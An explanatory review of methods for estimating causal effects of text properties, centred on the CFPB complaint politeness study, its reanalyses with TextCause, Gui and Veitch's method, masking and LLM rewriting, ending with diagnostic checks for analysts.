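The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned and records how long the company takes to deal with it. Pryzant and colleagues, who call their analysis a pilot study, prepared the data as follows:

1. They counted a response as timely if it came within 15 days.
2. They paired each timely complaint with the untimely complaint whose wording was most similar, using a measure that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. They kept the 4,000 closest pairs, or 8,000 complaints.
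3. They scored every complaint for politeness with a program made for social scientists, which uses a classifier trained on hand-labelled texts.
4. They labelled the top quarter of scores polite and the bottom quarter not polite, and discarded the middle half. This left 4,000 complaints.

The covariate records whether a complaint concerns a mortgage or a bank account. The estimates, in percentage points, are these:

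| Estimator | Effect of politeness on a timely response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 3.01 | 0.3 |
| Adjusted for the covariate | 4.03 | 0.4 |
| T-boost | 9.64 | 0.5 |
| W-Adjust | 6.30 | 1.6 |
| TextCause | 10.30 | 2.1 |

Pryzant and colleagues conclude that perceived politeness may speed up responses. Because the estimate grows as they adjust for more information, they also infer that real studies contain a significant amount of confounding. The growth gives only limited support for that second conclusion, because most of it comes from relabelling by T-boost. T-boost alone raises the estimate from 4.03 to 9.64, and then adjusting for the text adds only 0.66. Without T-boost, adjusting for the text adds 2.27 points, which is less than 1.5 standard errors.

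T-boost counts as polite some complaints that the politeness program put in the least polite quarter, which is hard to justify. Relying more on positive labels than negative ones makes sense when the labels come from a word list, but here the two groups come from opposite ends of the same score, so there is no obvious reason to trust one more than the other.

The reported standard errors are also too small to reflect the uncertainty from having only 4,000 complaints. With about 2,000 complaints in each group and about half of them answered on time, the standard error of the unadjusted difference should be about 1.6 percentage points, not 0.3. The published figure probably measures how much the estimate varied between runs on the same data. A standard error of 1.6 points would give the unadjusted effect a 95% interval from about zero to 6 points.

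### What ten points would mean for all complaints

Because the study paired complaints that got a timely response with ones that didn't, timely responses make up exactly half of the 8,000 complaints and roughly half of the final 4,000. The share is far higher in the full database. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, used 54,816 complaints from the same source and seem to have found only 1,712 without a timely response, or about 3%. The study's percentage-point estimates therefore don't carry over to complaints in general. Pryzant and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their design.

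A rough calculation shows how much balancing the sample can enlarge the gap. Suppose a balanced sample has 1,000 polite complaints, 550 of which got timely responses, and 1,000 others, 450 of which did, a gap of 10 points. If the full database has 31 timely responses for every late one, multiplying the timely counts by 31 restores that ratio. The polite group then has 17,050 timely responses and 450 late ones, and the other group has 13,950 and 550. The timely rates are 97.4% and 96.2%, a gap of only 1.2 points. The calculation is rough because the pairing also selected complaints by their wording. Politeness would still cut the risk of a late response by about a third, which could matter to someone waiting for an answer.

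The study also compares the most polite complaints with the least polite, so making an average letter slightly more polite would presumably have less than the full effect.

### Which company, and which topic

The covariate has only two values and misses much of what affects response times. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a machine-learning analysis of the same database that does not study politeness, reports that differences between companies dominate the variation in outcomes and that timely response rates change over time. A slow company can therefore bias the estimate just as a backlog can, except where the letters reveal which company it is.

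Topic matters too. Ayers and colleagues trained a neural network to find phrases that predict a timely response. References to banking processes were associated with a higher chance of a timely response, while payday loans, debt collection and phone calls seemed to be associated with a lower chance. Egami and colleagues had found a similar pattern for debt collection, and suggested that debt collectors care less about their reputation with the people they pursue. Ayers and colleagues also found a hint that style matters, because contractions such as "I've" were associated with a lower chance of a timely response, though the interval for that estimate included zero. They doubt that their estimates are causal and recommend testing such features in experiments.

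### Two later analyses of the complaints

Gui and Veitch repeated the politeness study, and Neubrander and colleagues used the same source to study hedging, the use of tentative language. In the table, "masking" means hiding the words that define hedging from the language model during training. Effects are again in percentage points.

| Study | Estimator | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
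| Gui and Veitch, politeness | Unadjusted | −3.8 | −6.8 to −0.7 |
| | Outcome-only | 19.5 | 19.1 to 19.9 |
| | Outcome model and propensity score | 20.0 | 17.1 to 22.9 |
| Neubrander and colleagues, hedging | Unadjusted | −3.3 | none reported |
| | Masking | −0.6 | −3.5 to 2.3 |
| | TextCause without T-boost | −2.2 | −4.6 to −0.5 |
| | Gui and Veitch's method, extreme propensity scores dropped | 0.3 | −7.4 to 7.5 |
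| | Gui and Veitch's method, extreme propensity scores capped | −1.7 | −9.6 to 5.2 |

Both studies found a positive effect of politeness after adjusting for the text, but the estimates differed in size (10.3 and 20.0 points). The unadjusted differences had opposite signs (+3.0 and −3.8).

The estimates may differ in size partly because they measure different effects. Gui and Veitch average over just the polite complaints, and count only the part of the effect that runs through words that depend on politeness alone. Pryzant and colleagues average over all the complaints in their sample. If politeness helps most on the topics that people tend to write about politely, the average over polite complaints will be larger.

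That can't explain the unadjusted figures, which are differences between two group averages and don't depend on what the analyst wants to estimate. The gap of nearly 7 points is also too large to be due to chance if the samples were independent. Gui and Veitch say they followed the same pipeline, but they may have downloaded different complaints, and response rates vary between periods and companies.

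The published complaint results may also have the wrong sign. Neubrander and colleagues report that the original TextCause code subtracts the treated outcome from the control outcome, the reverse of the usual order, and that they corrected this. If the published results came from the uncorrected code, the unadjusted difference would be −3.0, close to Gui and Veitch's −3.8. But if the same correction applied to all five estimates, TextCause's would become −10.3, and the two studies' results would conflict on whether politeness helps. Nobody has shown that this happened, and finding out would require rerunning the original analysis.

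In the later result, adjustment moves the estimate by almost 24 points, from −3.8 to 20.0. For this to be right, the polite complaints must have had other features that made a timely response about 24 points less likely than for the impolite ones. That would be a lot of confounding, given that the pairing had already matched timely complaints to untimely ones with similar wording. The interval for the outcome-only estimate is also implausibly narrow, at less than one point wide, because it was computed as if the fitted language model were exactly right.

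The hedging study is useful mainly for comparing methods on nearly the same data. It doesn't test the politeness result directly, because it concerns a different property. Neubrander and colleagues took complaints from a three-year window, paired them in the same way and again kept 4,000 pairs. They measured hedging relative to words used to insist that a statement is true, and compared the quarter of complaints with the most hedging to the quarter with the least. They also trained and tested the models on separate complaints, whereas the original application used all the data for both.

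TextCause is the only method there whose interval excludes zero. Its estimate is still two-thirds of the unadjusted difference, and Neubrander and colleagues suspect that it adjusted too little. That fits the Amazon results, in which TextCause failed to remove much of the confounding. But TextCause's estimate of −2.2 is well within the masking interval, so the two methods' estimates are compatible and hedging may still have a small negative effect. Neubrander and colleagues also cite the agreement between masking and Gui and Veitch's method as support, but that method's intervals are about 15 points wide and would be consistent with almost any modest effect.

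## Where adjusting for the text fails, and what later methods do instead

An analyst who suspects that TextCause adjusted for too little can't fix this by adjusting for the full text, because the propensity score would then be 0 or 1 for every complaint and overlap would fail completely. The adjustment needs a summary of the text that omits the signs of politeness but keeps every confounder. Such a summary is hard to construct because confounders such as topic also help predict politeness.

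*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, by Lin and co-authors, describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A richer summary of the remaining text improves fidelity because it explains more of the outcome. But it also makes texts with the property easier to tell from texts without it. This reduces overlap, so the estimate comes to depend on large weights for a few comparable texts. Lin and co-authors also calculate how strongly the omitted language would have to be related to both the property and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. The analyst still has to judge whether language that influential is missing.

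Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how much overlap a summary can leave. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when guessing the property from the summary. Then

share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

Even the best classifier is wrong at least a fraction α of the time on texts with propensity scores between α and 1 − α, so a low error rate means that few texts are in that range. For example, if a classifier can guess politeness from the summary with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of complaints have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

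An outcome-only estimator such as W-Adjust gives no warning when this happens. Both of its heads predict an outcome for every text, even if the head for impolite complaints was trained on nothing resembling the polite ones.

### Adjusting for two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch keep the two predictions that W-Adjust makes for each text, one with the property and one without, and discard the rest of the summary. If the predictions are right, they contain everything in the text that bears on the expected outcome. A polite and a curt complaint with the same pair of predictions are then comparable, and words that only reveal politeness play no part. The method has three steps:

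1. Divide the texts into five parts. Train DistilBERT on four of them, predict both outcomes for the fifth, and rotate until every text has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
2. Estimate the propensity score g from the two predictions alone.
3. Combine the predictions and the scores by double machine learning, a technique in which the error depends mainly on the product of the two models' errors, so that moderate errors in each do less damage.

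With p for the share of texts that have the property and Q̂(0) for the predicted outcome without it, the estimate is the average over all texts of

T(Y − Q̂(0)) / p − (1 − T)(Y − Q̂(0)) g / (p(1 − g))

Suppose that companies answer 75% of polite complaints on time, and that the model predicts 62% for the same complaints had they not been polite. The first term gives an effect of 13 percentage points. The second term measures the model's error on actual impolite complaints, weighted to resemble the polite ones. If companies answered those complaints on time 3 points more often than the model predicted, the estimate falls to 10 points.

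The result is a controlled direct effect, the narrower effect that Gui and Veitch aim to measure. For valid confidence intervals, the outcome model's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts, whereas the outcome-only estimator requires a rate of n^(−1/2). With 10,000 texts, these rates correspond to errors of roughly 0.1 and 0.01, and a language model is much more likely to reach 0.1.

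Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the outcome-only estimator was off by 0.08 to 0.56 on average, and theirs by 0.002 to 0.11. Theirs did slightly worse in one setting, with low noise, weak confounding and no true effect. The outcome-only estimator's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 0 to 2% of runs, compared with 57 to 87% for theirs.

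That is a large improvement, but the intervals still miss the truth in 13 to 43% of runs, when 95% intervals should miss it in about 5%. Gui and Veitch suggest that better language models might close the gap. The outcome-only estimator has near-zero coverage partly because its intervals ignore uncertainty in the fitted model, as they do in Gui and Veitch's complaint study. Refitting the model on resampled data would widen the intervals but would not remove the bias.

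The first step has another weakness. Gui and Veitch also train DistilBERT to predict the property so that it doesn't drop confounders. This makes it more likely to learn the words that reveal the property, and if those words influence the two outcome predictions, the overlap problem returns.

### Hiding the words that define the property

To fix this, Neubrander and colleagues hide those words before the model learns its summary. If the treatment is positive language, they hide the verbs in "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie", and the model can still learn that one is about a book and the other about a movie.

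If the text left after deleting the words reveals nothing about the property beyond what the true confounders reveal, the propensity score given that text is an average of the true scores. It is therefore guaranteed to lie between 0.1 and 0.9 when all the true scores do. This guarantee suits methods that only count words. For DistilBERT, which also uses word order, Neubrander and colleagues replace those words with masks during training, then let the trained model read the full text when making its estimates. The pattern of masks could reveal the property, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. They also add a penalty for propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

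Their main test uses about 13,500 Amazon entries on health and personal care products, with simulated purchases. The table gives the average error in percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes. The last column gives the typical share of scores between 0.1 and 0.9 when confounding is weak.

| Estimator | Weak confounding | Strong confounding | Scores in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 15.1 | 23.5 | – |
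| TextCause without T-boost | 15.3 | 23.7 | – |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores dropped | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2% |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores capped | 16.9 | 19.1 | 2% |
| Penalty without masking | 9.8 | 14.4 | 76% |
| Masking without penalty | 3.6 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Masking with penalty | 2.9 | 10.0 | 96% |

TextCause removed none of the confounding here. Gui and Veitch's method did well on average after texts with extreme scores were removed, but only about 30 of the roughly 1,350 test entries remained, and its estimates varied by about 15 points from run to run.

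Under strong confounding, adding the penalty to masking doubled the error, even though it put nearly all the scores in the desired moderate range. The penalty can make the model lose information about real confounders along with the property. When training rewards moderate scores, a high share of them is therefore weak evidence of a good adjustment.

LEACE, a technique that removes all linear traces of a chosen concept from a model's summary, has an extreme form of the same problem. In a separate simulation with topic models, LEACE left almost no extreme scores, but its estimates were the same as those made with no adjustment.

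The simulation also favours masking because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked reviews, so masking could not hide any of them. In real texts, a word that defines the property may also carry information about a confounder, and masking the word would hide that information.

The larger limitation is that someone must be able to list the words. That is possible for hedging or partisan vocabulary, but a complaint may be curt without containing a rude word. Neubrander and colleagues suggest masking other cues where the analyst can identify them, and using the penalty alone where there is no list. In the table, the penalty alone removed only about a third of the error under weak confounding.

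### Changing the text instead of adjusting for it

An experimenter can avoid much of this by producing pairs of texts that differ only in the property. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, did this for intellectual humility in political arguments:

1. Writers produced 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, about half of them humble.
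2. Editors reversed the humility of each argument and tried to leave everything else alone. One original called guns "weapons of murder", and the humbler edit said they can be.
3. Other participants, each assigned texts at random, rated the arguments. This gave 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts.
4. The estimate compares each original with its own edits and averages the differences, so anything the editors preserved cancels out.

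After edits that moved humility the wrong way were removed, humble language lowered perceived aggressiveness by 0.57 points on a five-point scale. It also made arguments seem slightly less informative (0.17 points) and less persuasive to the reader (0.16 points). The design works only if the editors changed nothing else. The ratings confirm that most edits changed humility as instructed, but they can't show that everything else stayed the same.

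Tierney and colleagues then used the experiment to test methods for observational data. They selected texts based on how respectful readers found them, and raised the outcomes of respectful texts, so that respectfulness confounded the comparison. TextCause kept finding no effect. Gui and Veitch's method gave results close to the unadjusted difference. Weighting texts by a propensity score based on word counts consistently gave results close to the experimental one, but predicting the outcome from the same word counts did not.

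The participants learned a definition of humility that includes respect for other people's beliefs, so the editors would naturally have changed respectfulness too. The benchmark's experimental estimate may therefore include some of the effect of respect, which an estimator that holds the rest of the text fixed is supposed to exclude. This makes the benchmark a less clean test, but it doesn't explain why word counts did so well.

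Imai and Nakamura have a language model produce the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, and record its internal representation as it does so. In the version of Llama 3 they used, this representation is the 4,096 numbers at the last word or word fragment. A small network compresses these numbers into a summary that predicts the outcome with and without the property. Unlike Gui and Veitch, they don't train the summary to predict the property. After training, they estimate the propensity score from the summary and apply double machine learning.

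In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies of politicians, when the property and the confounders were separable, this method had less bias than the other methods tested, and its intervals had close to the correct coverage. When the property and the confounder were overlapping topics, every method failed, including this one.

They also reanalysed Fong and Grimmer's candidate experiment, which used ratings from 0 to 100. The treatment was a mention of military service, which occurred in only 7% of the 5,291 observations.

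| Estimator | Effect on rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| TextCause-style outcome model | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
| Gui and Veitch | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

Nobody knows the true effect, but an estimate of 45.7 points is not believable on this scale, and the estimate of 4.9 is in the same direction as Fong and Grimmer's original finding. For the two rival methods, all 5,291 propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. An analyst who had looked at these scores would not have reported the 45.7-point estimate, which depends on capping them.

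Rewriting by a language model is cheaper than hiring editors but may change more than the analyst asked for. *RATE* (2024), which Veitch co-wrote, addresses this problem in studies of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, such as its length, and then rewrites the result to change it back. *RATE* compares the two rewritten versions, so incidental changes such as corrected typos are present in both and tend to cancel. This works well for reward models because they can score any text, whereas studying a complaints desk this way would require sending it the rewritten letters.

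*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, by Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, combines language-model rewriting with observational data. One of its examples is how making social media posts less angry would affect engagement. The rewritten posts have no recorded outcomes, so the estimated effect still depends on a model's predictions.

### How much the comparisons prove

All four comparisons that include TextCause come from researchers proposing another method, although one of them, Veitch, also co-wrote the TextCause paper. Each comparison uses the true labels, so T-boost has no label errors to correct and only the text adjustment is tested. That is a fair test of the adjustment, but it doesn't show how any of these methods performs when the labels are also wrong.

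It may also explain why TextCause looks so much worse here than in its own paper. In the original tests, label errors probably offset some of the leftover confounding. With perfect labels, there are no such errors to offset it.

The two papers from Duke University disagree about why TextCause fails. Tierney and colleagues argue that its summary of the text encodes the treatment. Both heads can then account for the difference in outcomes using the summary alone and make the same prediction for each text, so the estimated effect is zero. They reached this diagnosis by elimination, reasoning that an estimator that had only missed the confounding would give results like the unadjusted difference. Neubrander and colleagues found results like the unadjusted difference and concluded that TextCause misses the confounding.

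Differences in the code could account for both findings. The TextCause paper describes training on the outcome and on hidden words, but not on the treatment. Later accounts of the software conflict:

- Imai and Nakamura say that the released code does train on the treatment, and they gave that part full weight in their comparisons.
- Tierney and colleagues say the same and kept the treatment part in their runs.
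- Neubrander and colleagues, who include two authors of the earlier Duke paper, say that the code can predict the treatment but gives this zero weight in training.

A third-party adaptation, the *CausalBert API* in CausalNLP, supports the last account. Its default weights are 0 for the treatment, 0.1 for the outcome and 1.0 for hidden words. The last two match the TextCause paper, but the adapters could have changed the treatment weight. *Causal Bert* by rpryzant, a possible source of confusion, is a separate program that implements the earlier method of Veitch, Sridhar and Blei. It does train on the treatment, with a weight of 1.0 or 0.1 in its examples.

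Zero seems the more likely default weight for TextCause, but confirming this requires checking the original release. If the default is zero, the −4.3 for military service comes from a different estimator than the published one. The descriptions in both Duke papers may then be accurate for the versions they used, since training on the treatment would make the model more likely to encode it, and leaving it out would allow the model to omit confounders.

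### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

1. **Plot the propensity scores.** TextCause doesn't produce them, so the analyst must train a classifier to predict the property from the summary used for adjustment, and apply it to texts that neither model has seen. If most scores are near 0 or 1, the data can't support the comparison, and capping the scores doesn't repair it. Moderate scores are necessary but not sufficient, because a summary that ignores the confounders also produces them. Imai and Nakamura warn that the scores were an unreliable guide for Gui and Veitch's method, which did badly under strong confounding even where the scores were widely spread.
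2. **Compare with simpler estimates.** If the adjusted estimate barely differs from the unadjusted one although topic clearly matters, the adjustment has probably failed. Weighting by word counts is a cheap second opinion.
3. **Simulate outcomes on the same texts.** The analyst should choose a known effect and a confounder that appears only in the wording, hide the confounder from the estimator, and see whether the estimator recovers the effect.
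4. **Separate training from estimation, and repeat the whole procedure.** Refitting the language model on resampled data shows how much the estimate really varies.
5. **Read the code's settings.** The weight on predicting the treatment and the order of subtraction can both change the answer.
6. **Edit some texts.** Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a language model change only the property, collecting new outcomes, and checking that the estimated effect stays about the same. For complaints this would mean a small experiment, with people who handle complaints judging matched polite and curt versions of the same letter.
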